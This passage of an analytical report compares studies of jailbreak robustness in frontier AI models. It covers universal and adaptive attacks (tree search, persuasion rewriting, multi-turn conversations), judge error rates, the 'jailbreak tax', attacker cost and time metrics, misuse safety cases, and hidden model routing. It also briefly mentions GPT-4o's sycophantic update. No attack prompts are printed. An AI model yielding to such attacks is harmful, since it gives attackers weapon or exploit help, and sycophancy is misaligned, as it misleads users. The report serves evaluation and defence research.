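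The team also scored only text replies in a chat. None of the models had tools or worked through a long task as an agent. This setup reasonably represents someone asking for instructions to make a toxin. It represents cyberattacks less well, because an agent can carry out parts of the attack itself, and the harm may be spread over many commands that look ordinary individually.

Another gap is that all 360 requests were harmful, so FAR.AI's figures cannot show how much of Fable 5's strength came from refusing legitimate requests as well. A service that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain and be useless to chemists. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that corrects for this by including harmless requests on the same subjects. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless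 ones it answers, and gives more weight to the first.

The Minimal Standard is also somewhat circular. FAR.AI built it from defences that leading developers already run, so it is not very surprising that two of those developers pass. This is acceptable for a minimum, because failing means that a developer has not done what its competitors have shown to be possible, and FAR.AI stresses that passing does not certify a model as secure.

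Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, told WIRED in July 2026 that nobody should read FAR.AI's result as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI would agree that the test is not comprehensive. The point about severity has some merit, since the team checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help someone build a weapon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to use. FAR.AI measured something close to scope and ease of use, but not capability gain. Gemini's 231 universal jailbreaks would be less alarming if they gave attackers little capability,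 but Shah's reply gives no evidence that this is the case.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

A second study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. It attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model without safeguards of its own wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four called the answer harmful.

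The study compares four families of attack. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and ready-made templates, apply the same change to every request. One-shot persuasion rewrites each request once, without seeing any reply. In repeated rewriting, the attacking model uses each refusal to revise the request and tries again. Tree search does the same along several branches, dropping the less promising ones. The table gives the attack success rates.

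| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. This is consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for either model. But under tree search, Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer to about one request in twelve, and Fable 5 to about one in twenty. Testing only fixed disguises would have made both models seem nearly unbreakable.

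The two studies are consistent because they measure different things. FAR.AI looked for one attack that works on most requests in a domain, while Franco let the attacker look for a new wording for each request. A system can have no universal jailbreak and still give hundreds of harmful answers to individually reworded requests. Franco's categories also include discrimination, copyright and medical advice, for which a developer may have weaker filters than for weapons. In cybersecurity, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of requests with Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% with Fable 5, so Franco's study is not good evidence that adaptive attacks get past Fable 5's strictest safeguards.

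The distinction between static and adaptive attacks is also less clear-cut than it sounds. FAR.AI would class one-shot persuasion as static, since the attacker never sees a reply. Against Fable 5.1, this method did nearly as well as tree search and produced 597 of the 1,282 harmful answers that Franco confirmed. Fable 5's good leaderboard result may therefore not carry over to Fable 5.1, even for static attacks.

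In Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, the attacking model also changed between the two rounds, so the newer target may have faced a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all the rates by a similar amount, whereas persuasion gained far more than tree search. This argument is not fully convincing, because good writing may matter most when the attacker gets only one try, and less when it can correct its mistakes. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so.

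The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91% of the persuasion and tree-search attacks, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the attacks that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so most of the gap between them disappears. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from declining to engage.

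Subtracting empty replies is strange in a test of safeguards, because a filter is meant to block requests and an attacker who receives an empty reply has received no help. The adjusted rate is useful for estimating what might happen if the blocking failed, but only roughly, because the requests that Fable 5 answered are the ones that got past its defences, and they may differ from those that Opus 4.8 answered. Under persuasion the adjustment changes little, and Fable 5.1 still does worst, at 9.5% against 0.7% for Fable 5.

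Adapting took little effort. When tree search worked, it needed no human expert and usually succeeded within the first two steps. Cost still limited the study and led Franco to abandon the repeated-rewriting run against Fable 5.1.

Human experts adapt more freely than any of these programs. The British government reported in 2025 that the AI Security Institute's experts had broken every system they tested. Xander Davies of the institute reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. An adaptive test on subjects that are easy to jailbreak can therefore make a system look much weaker than it is on the most dangerous subjects. Davies also found that more capable models were hardly more resistant to jailbreaks, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10%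 of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Companies have begun to collect human attacks on a large scale. The security firm Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because contestants don't know which model they face, they can't look up a known attack on it, and they can't spend weeks preparing for one particular system, as a determined attacker could.

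### One message or a whole conversation

Whether an attacker adapts is separate from how many messages a conversation has. An attacker can learn from a refusal and start a new conversation, or can send a series of messages fixed in advance, as FAR.AI did with its follow-ups. Many common benchmarks use a single message and a single reply, so they miss attackers who approach a subject gradually or split a task into parts that look harmless.

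Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models, sending 2,006 single prompts to each and making 6,986 attacks in longer conversations. Single-prompt results were a poor guide to results in longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over several. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18% to 73%. Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in conversations.

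A customer who compares models only on a single-message test can miss large differences in how well they resist attacks spread over several messages. In the clearest case, single-prompt attacks succeeded about 34% of the time against both Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning). Over several messages, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Nova 2 Lite, the lowest rate of all 15 models, and 88% against Grok, the highest.

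Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers distrust the models' own protections, but the paper's limitations are a better reason for caution. Conley and Chang say they studied the behaviour of base models, not finished products with filters and system prompts. The single prompts and the conversations seem to cover different topics, so some of the gap may come from what the attacker asked rather than the number of messages. The researchers also made nearly five attacks per conversation on average but calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent, so the true margins are probably wider. These limitations are unlikely to explain a difference between 8% and 88%, but they could explain some of the smaller gaps.

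The opposite results for the Nova models are also evidence against a simple rule that longer conversations are more dangerous. *APort Vault* (2026), a test in which attackers tried to make AI payment agents send money without permission, shows how one technique can make such a rule appear to hold. Across the categories that the paper lists for its middle levels of difficulty, 10 of 36,637 single-message attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 34,913 longer ones, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the rate. But 112 of the 130 came from a single category, in which the successful attacks relied on forged receipts. Without that category, the increase is only about twofold, based on 9 single-message successes and 18 longer ones. (The sums are not the paper's own.) The paper recommends reporting results by technique and does not extend the finding to other kinds of attack.

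Longer conversations are also harder to score, because a model may refuse the final request after giving useful information earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over several turns, compares the success rates that attack developers reported with their own judges to the rates when three judges had to agree. Some rates fell substantially, and they fell most for attacks whose developers had used lenient judges. Part of the apparent advantage of one attack over another therefore comes from differences in scoring.

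A small government test suggests that ordinary conversation can be enough to get past a model's safeguards. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok refused at first, but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests in two scenarios are too few to establish a failure rate or rank the companies, but they show why a fixed set of opening messages, however large, can miss failures that occur after the first refusal.

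The newest closed models still differ when testers use both single-message and longer jailbreaks. Gray Swan uses both to test chemical and biological safeguards, and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, that chance is 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. Google's model is again weaker than OpenAI's, but the gap looks far smaller than in FAR.AI's test, which found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google and none for OpenAI. Google may have improved its safeguards since July. The tests also use different measures. Gray Swan's rate includes every successful attempt, while FAR.AI counts an attack only if it works on at least three quarters of a domain.

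## How far can a score be trusted, including a score of zero?

Every attack success rate depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help. FAR.AI's test of seven closed models produced too many answers for people to read, so Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, give each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The compliance score is for how fully the answer carries out the harmful request, and the relevance score is for whether it addresses that request or a different one. The rubric score is the model's estimate of how much of a list of harmful details the answer contains. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

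The lists of harmful details also came from an AI model. The team collected ten answers to each request from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, discarded those that did not comply, and had the same model extract the harmful content. A good answer could therefore score badly because it uses a method missing from DeepSeek's answers. An answer could also score well by repeating DeepSeek's mistakes.

### Checking the judge against people

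Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. They were experts in jailbreaks, not weapons, so they judged whether an answer was specific and on topic. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The judge and the labellers disagreed about 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 18. By the final labels, the judge had wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 answers that were not jailbreaks (2.3%) and had missed 58 of the 246 that were (23.6%). Nobody re-examined the other 516 answers, so mistakes the judge shared with a labeller are still in the data, and the review could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

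These two error rates allow a rough correction, which FAR.AI does not make itself:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − true rate) × 0.023

An attack that works on 75% of requests would score about 58% (0.75 × 0.764 + 0.25 × 0.023 = 0.579), well below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

The correction assumes that the pooled error rates hold for every attack and every model, but there is good reason to doubt this. The judge missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 5 of 44 in cybersecurity. If it missed a third of biology jailbreaks for every attack, even an attack that always worked would average only 67% and fall short of the bar. Yet FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss a smaller share of jailbreaks from some attacks than from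 others. Its misses may still help explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four newest models.

Because of how FAR.AI chose its sample, the judge's miss rate there (the share of real jailbreaks it fails to flag) may also differ from its miss rate in the full test. All of the confirmed jailbreaks came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for these two models the team picked roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. Such a sample gives a good estimate of how often a flag is right (188 of 194, or 97%) and how often an unflagged answer is really a jailbreak (58 of 206, or 28%). But the miss rate also depends on how common flagged answers are in the full test. If those two percentages held for every attack, the judge would miss about 7% of the real jailbreaks from an attack whose answers it flags 80% of the time, and more than half from one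 whose answers it flags 20% of the time.

The false-alarm rate varies as well. When FAR.AI sent its requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro without any disguise, roughly 2,900 of the 3,600 attempts got past the early filters and produced a text reply. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 66 of those replies, but it flagged replies to only one request. It seems to raise fewer false alarms on plain refusals than on the half-answers that jailbreaks often produce. False alarms matter more when the reported rates are very low, as they were for the fixed disguises in Franco's study. Franco's rule that four of five judges must agree should reduce false alarms but probably increases misses.

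Nobody knows the judge's miss rate for the most robust models. FAR.AI checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, found no real jailbreaks, so there was nothing for the judge to miss. Labellers had initially marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbreaks, but the judge had flagged none of them, and the reviewers agreed with the judge. Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors do not change their ranking because the error rates are similar across models. Their evidence on misses comes from two less robust models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%). The ranking is probably still right, because the judge would have to miss nearly every jailbreak to reduce a count of hundreds of universal jailbreaks to zero.

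### Does a jailbroken answer still help?

FAR.AI did not score whether an answer was accurate or how much it would raise someone's chance of causing harm (its uplift). An answer full of confidently stated mistakes could therefore pass on all three of the judge's scores.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure lost accuracy without asking anyone to check a bomb recipe. They took harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, for instance by training a model to decline anything mathematical. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses, counting only questions it answered:

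jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of its accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds. A model that falls from 80% correct to 60% has a tax of 25%. Across eight kinds of attack on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, so a high success rate did not mean good answers. The researchers also found no sign that the more capable models of the time lost less accuracy.

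A year later, Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion about newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Many of the attacks hide the request in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed because they could not decode it. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

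The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they used different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues measured the largest losses in answer quality for attacks in which another AI model rewrites the request, which can change the question itself. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the question intact. Their finding that stronger models lose less quality is convincing for those attacks, but they did not test it on rewriting. FAR.AI's attacks are also mostly templates, so the answers they produce probably lose little quality on strong models. Franco's most successful attacks rewrote each request, so some of the harmful answers they obtained may be less useful than a reader would expect from the success rate.

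Timm and colleagues slightly overstate the Anthropic study's findings when they cite it as evidence that the tax "disappears" as models improve. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to refuse nothing lost 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. The tax may be close to zero for an attacker who wants facts but substantial for one who wants the model to do long, difficult work.

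In the most worrying result, an automated attack that Zhu and colleagues ran against Anthropic's own filters got past them in 92% to 100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Under the attack, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost about 2% of its accuracy on the harmless questions. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks did not get past current filters, so their effect on accuracy matters less in practice. The study covers one family of models and assumes that accuracy losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Findings from the British AI Security Institute give that assumption some support. The forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

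### What can zero successes rule out?

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. Some attacks may still work, since a random sample can miss them. If a share p of all attacks works, the chance that n random draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the statistical rule of three, the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 draws. FAR.AI's components combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so 300,000 of them could work without contradicting the result.

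The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the sample. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over 23 ways of carrying a request, so 300,000 is a rough figure. The 500 attacks assembled by an experienced red-teamer cannot lower the limit to 3/1,500, because they were not drawn at random. Their failure is probably better evidence than 500 more random draws would be, since the same attacks did very well against Grok and Gemini, but there is no simple formula for how much better. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so neither set supports any limit on those.

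The rule of three also assumes that the test recognises every working attack it tries. The 3% chance that an attack with a true success rate of 75% fails FAR.AI's first stage of 8 requests holds only for a perfect judge. With the judge's pooled error rates, the attack appears to work only 58% of the time, and it fails this screen about 21% of the time. The final stage is a much larger obstacle. The table gives the chances for three attacks under the pooled error rates, treating each request as independent. (FAR.AI did not publish these calculations.)

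| True success rate | Appears as | Fails the 8-request screen | Reaches 54 of 72 in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 69% | 7% | 17% |
| 100% | 76% | 2% | 67% |

If all 1,000 random attacks had a true success rate of exactly 75%, the test would count about two of them as universal at most, on average, and might well count none. On these assumptions, a score of zero is almost no evidence against attacks near the 75% bar. The test is probably more sensitive than this, because the judge seems to miss fewer successes when an attack reliably gets full answers. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert attacks passed, and if the judge's miss rate were a uniform 23.6%, nearly all of those would have needed true success rates close to 100%. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence that near-perfect attacks are rare among the kinds tested,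 but weaker evidence about attacks that succeed 75% of the time.

A score of zero for universal jailbreaks also doesn't rule out narrow ones, which can have serious consequences, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. According to the security company F5 (2026), Amazon researchers had used the technique that led to the suspension to get Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal. A technique as narrow as Anthropic described would not count as universal under FAR.AI's definition, so FAR.AI's count would have been the same even if the technique had still worked on the restored model it tested.

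### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

FAR.AI also expresses robustness in dollars, as the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak. In the calculation, an attacker with FAR.AI's tools tries attacks from the pool in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred. The search stops at the first attack that passes. The expected cost is the product of four factors, shown here with invented values.

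| Factor | How to calculate it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | Average number of tokens at the provider's price | $0.05 |
| Attempts per attack | 8, plus 95 more for the 10% that pass the screen | 17.5 |
| Attacks tried per success | 1,000 attacks, of which 40 would be expected to pass | 25 |
| Redundancy | Allowance for successes that are variants of each other | 4 |

The result is 0.05 × 17.5 × 25 × 4, or about $88. A price cut by the provider would lower the first factor, and therefore the measured robustness, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

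FAR.AI estimates that screening cuts an attacker's cost of finding a jailbreak from $719 to $102 for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, and from about $6,200 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in cybersecurity.

The longer test uses 103 requests, a number that comes from a standard formula for sample size. FAR.AI wants the attacker to be able to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting an attack that reaches only 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one that reaches 85%:

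sample size = ((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 103

However, FAR.AI sets the pass mark at 78 of 103, which is just over 75%. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 75% would reach that mark almost half the time, even though the sample size was chosen to hold that risk at 5%. FAR.AI also marks down attacks with middling success rates, which reduces the chance to a little over a third. The flaw applies equally to every model, so it affects the dollar figures more than the order of the models. The 103-request test exists only in the cost model, since FAR.AI's own data has only 72 requests per domain.

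The redundancy factor is the most debatable of the four. FAR.AI compares the components of each pair of successful attacks, ignoring any that all the attacks share, and raises the cost when the overlap is large. If ten equally good attacks overlap with each other by half, the cost is multiplied by 5.5 (1 + 9 × 0.5). FAR.AI reasons that ten variants of one idea are like a single, slightly bigger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than ten scattered needles. The factor would make more sense for an attacker who tries one family of attacks at a time. The attacker in FAR.AI's model draws at random and is just as likely to hit one of ten similar attacks as one of ten different ones, so the factor makes weak models look more expensive to break than they are.

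### Why one model has two prices

The leaderboard reports $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are average costs, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With 63 jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, total spending must have been about $3,700 and $5,000. The appendix gives the modelled cost of finding the first jailbreak, which ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. (It leaves out biology, where the random search found none.)

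The modelled cost is higher partly because it includes the longer confirmation test and the redundancy factor. It also covers one domain at a time, while the average counts a jailbreak that works in any of the five. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the modelled cost is the more useful figure, although its extra assumptions make it easier to dispute. Neither figure includes the attacker's time or the cost of building the tools.

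For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI reports a cost of "more than $14,200", which it derives from the rule of three. It assumes the highest success rate consistent with a score of zero, about 3 in 1,000 attacks, and calculates the cost of finding one that works. FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average, and in a random search about one attacker in ten succeeds before spending a tenth of it.

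The figure also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tried 10,000 attacks without success, the limit on working attacks would be ten times lower and the minimum cost ten times higher, with no change to the model. The claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of a jailbreak varies by "over a hundredfold" therefore partly reflects FAR.AI's budget. The true ratio could be much larger than a hundred, or much smaller for an attacker who uses a better method than random search.

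It is also odd that FAR.AI gives the same minimum, $14,200, with and without screening everywhere it found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. By the published formula, the minimum should vary with each provider's prices and be lower for an attacker who screens first. The figure is best read as a rough indication of how far FAR.AI searched. It cannot show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok 4.5 in biology.

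FAR.AI checked how far its results depend on its assumptions. Changing the size of the screen moved the typical cost for Gemini from $285 to about $3,300 and for Grok from $122 to $925. The models kept the same order at every setting, which is a good reason to trust the ranking more than the costs.

### Hours instead of dollars

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a system by how long it takes experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than 7 hours in the newer one, which is the 40-fold improvement that the British government announced. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

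This is real progress, but the ratio is less exact than it sounds. The tester used an already public attack on the older system but had to invent one for the newer system, so the 10 minutes are mostly the time it took to find and apply an existing attack. The result can therefore depend heavily on whether someone has published a working attack, and the next publication could cut the 7 hours to minutes. The comparison also covers only two systems, in the domain that developers defend best. Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break.

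Measuring an attack in expert hours has some advantages over pricing it, as FAR.AI does. The institute's experts can adapt their methods to the system they are testing, as a serious attacker would, and their hours include time spent thinking, which a bill for tokens leaves out. But another team with different skills could get a different number, and the same team gets better with practice. Automation also makes hours harder to interpret, because a program can keep searching when the expert isn't working. Zhu and colleagues got 135 working variants of their automated attack from a single run.

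FAR.AI's prices, from July 2026, are the newer evidence, but they do not convert easily into hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, 7 hours of expert time would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum for Fable 5. The two figures describe different systems and methods, so they do not show that an expert could break Fable 5 for $1,400. They do suggest that an expert who adapts could cost much less than a random search, and that a determined attacker might pay less than $14,200.

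Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. It also suggests giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than testers do. An attack time measured under those conditions would be shorter, so it would not be comparable with the time from an ordinary outside test.

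### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and aims to show that safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the work, says the goal is to let developers base release decisions on measured results.

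The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person fulfils over time. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This scale accounts for any jailbreak tax, but it requires a version of the model without safeguards, which outsiders rarely have.

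The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would slow the red-teamers down and make the results erratic. In the main test, instead of banning red-teamers, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

A model of risk then uses these times. Its central formula is:

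risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long would-be attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant available and subtracts the risk with no assistant at all. (The published formula for the second case uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

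Safeguards enter through p(t), by adding time. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, reaching the same point also takes E(r), the time needed to get around them:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use 5 a day. This takes 20 days without safeguards, and 70 days if jailbreaking adds half a day to each request. If 40% of attackers would keep going for 20 days but only 5% for 70, the safeguards cut the number who get all the help they need by a factor of eight.

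If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak after one day, the project takes 21 days instead of 20, and the safeguards deter almost nobody. The institute's 40-fold improvement, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, then looks much less impressive, because both times are short compared with a project that takes weeks. The safeguards' value depends on how much longer a novice would need than an expert, and on whether the developer bans the account or blocks the jailbreak before the novice has finished. The institute expects a novice to need much longer but has not published a measurement of the difference.

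Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for Fable 5 is within that budget, but it would use nearly half of the money, and FAR.AI's tools are not public.

The safety case continues after the model is released because attackers keep learning. The developer continues testing, lets red-teamers use any jailbreak found online or on black markets, and must correct the system within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still had to finish long projects, so a month was fast enough. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and a different developer might need a shorter one.

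The argument relies heavily on the judgement of experts, who estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. Experts also decide whether the test requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, such as the assumption that an assistant affects risk only through time. They argue that a developer can choose values that tend to overstate the danger, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms. They describe the result as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" that is still generally better than no model.

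An outside tester can supply some of the evidence, mainly how long it takes to get around the safeguards. For the rest, the tester would need to know what the model can do without safeguards and how quickly the developer bans accounts and fixes weaknesses. Even with all of that, the method works best for attacks that take a long time. If an attacker could do serious damage with a handful of answers in a few days, as might happen with some cyberattacks, a developer that takes a month to respond would be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

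## How can anyone tell which system was tested?

A published test result usually identifies the system by a model name and a date. For ordinary software a version number is enough, because it leads to a fixed file. Anyone can check that they have the right file by computing its hash, a short string derived from the contents. Customers of a closed model never receive a file. They send requests to a name, and the provider decides which system configuration answers. (Some evaluators deliberately leave even the name out of their reports.)

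### What can change under a name

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled it back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

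The same gap hindered regulators a few months later. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

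Parts of a system other than its weights can change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with system prompts altered by rogue employees or bad updates. Changes can also be accidental. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

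Providers also put several models behind one name. Fortune (2025) reported at GPT-5's launch that the version in ChatGPT is a group of models behind a router, which switches to deeper reasoning for some requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the switch happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users who did not ask got no notice.

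Requests that look like misuse are handled similarly. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious cyber activity and reroute high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a more complex arrangement for two recent models. The table shows which model answers a flagged request in Anthropic's apps.

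| Subject of the flagged request | Sent to Opus 5 | Sent to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it. But it stays on the older model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so someone testing Opus 5 over a long conversation could mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

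The API, the software interface that most testers use, does not switch a blocked request to another model unless the customer sets up this fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that without the fallback, the reply to a blocked request carries a code that marks it as a classifier's refusal and names the policy area. Testers of these models can therefore tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Inspect, UK AISI's test framework, can turn the fallback on and record which model served each answer, but the fallback works only on Anthropic's own service, not on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services that also offer Claude.

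Such labels exist only if the provider chooses to show them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, users could not see its safeguards against helping to build frontier language models. Two days later, the company apologized ("We made the wrong tradeoff") and promised to make them visible, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The site also says that flagged requests had gone to Opus 4.8 without users being told, although press accounts disagree on that detail.

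A tester's own requests can also change the configuration. OpenAI temporarily applies extra checks to some accounts based on their recent usage, and new risky activity makes the checks last longer.

### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define a resolution as a mapping from an identifier, such as a model name, to a system configuration. When a customer sends a request to "Claude Opus 5", the name resolves to whatever weights, prompts, filters and software produce the answer. An identifier can also resolve to nothing, as the name Fable 5 did for the public while the model was suspended.

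A resolution has referential stability for an identifier i over a context C if the identifier leads to the same configuration s every time:

r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C

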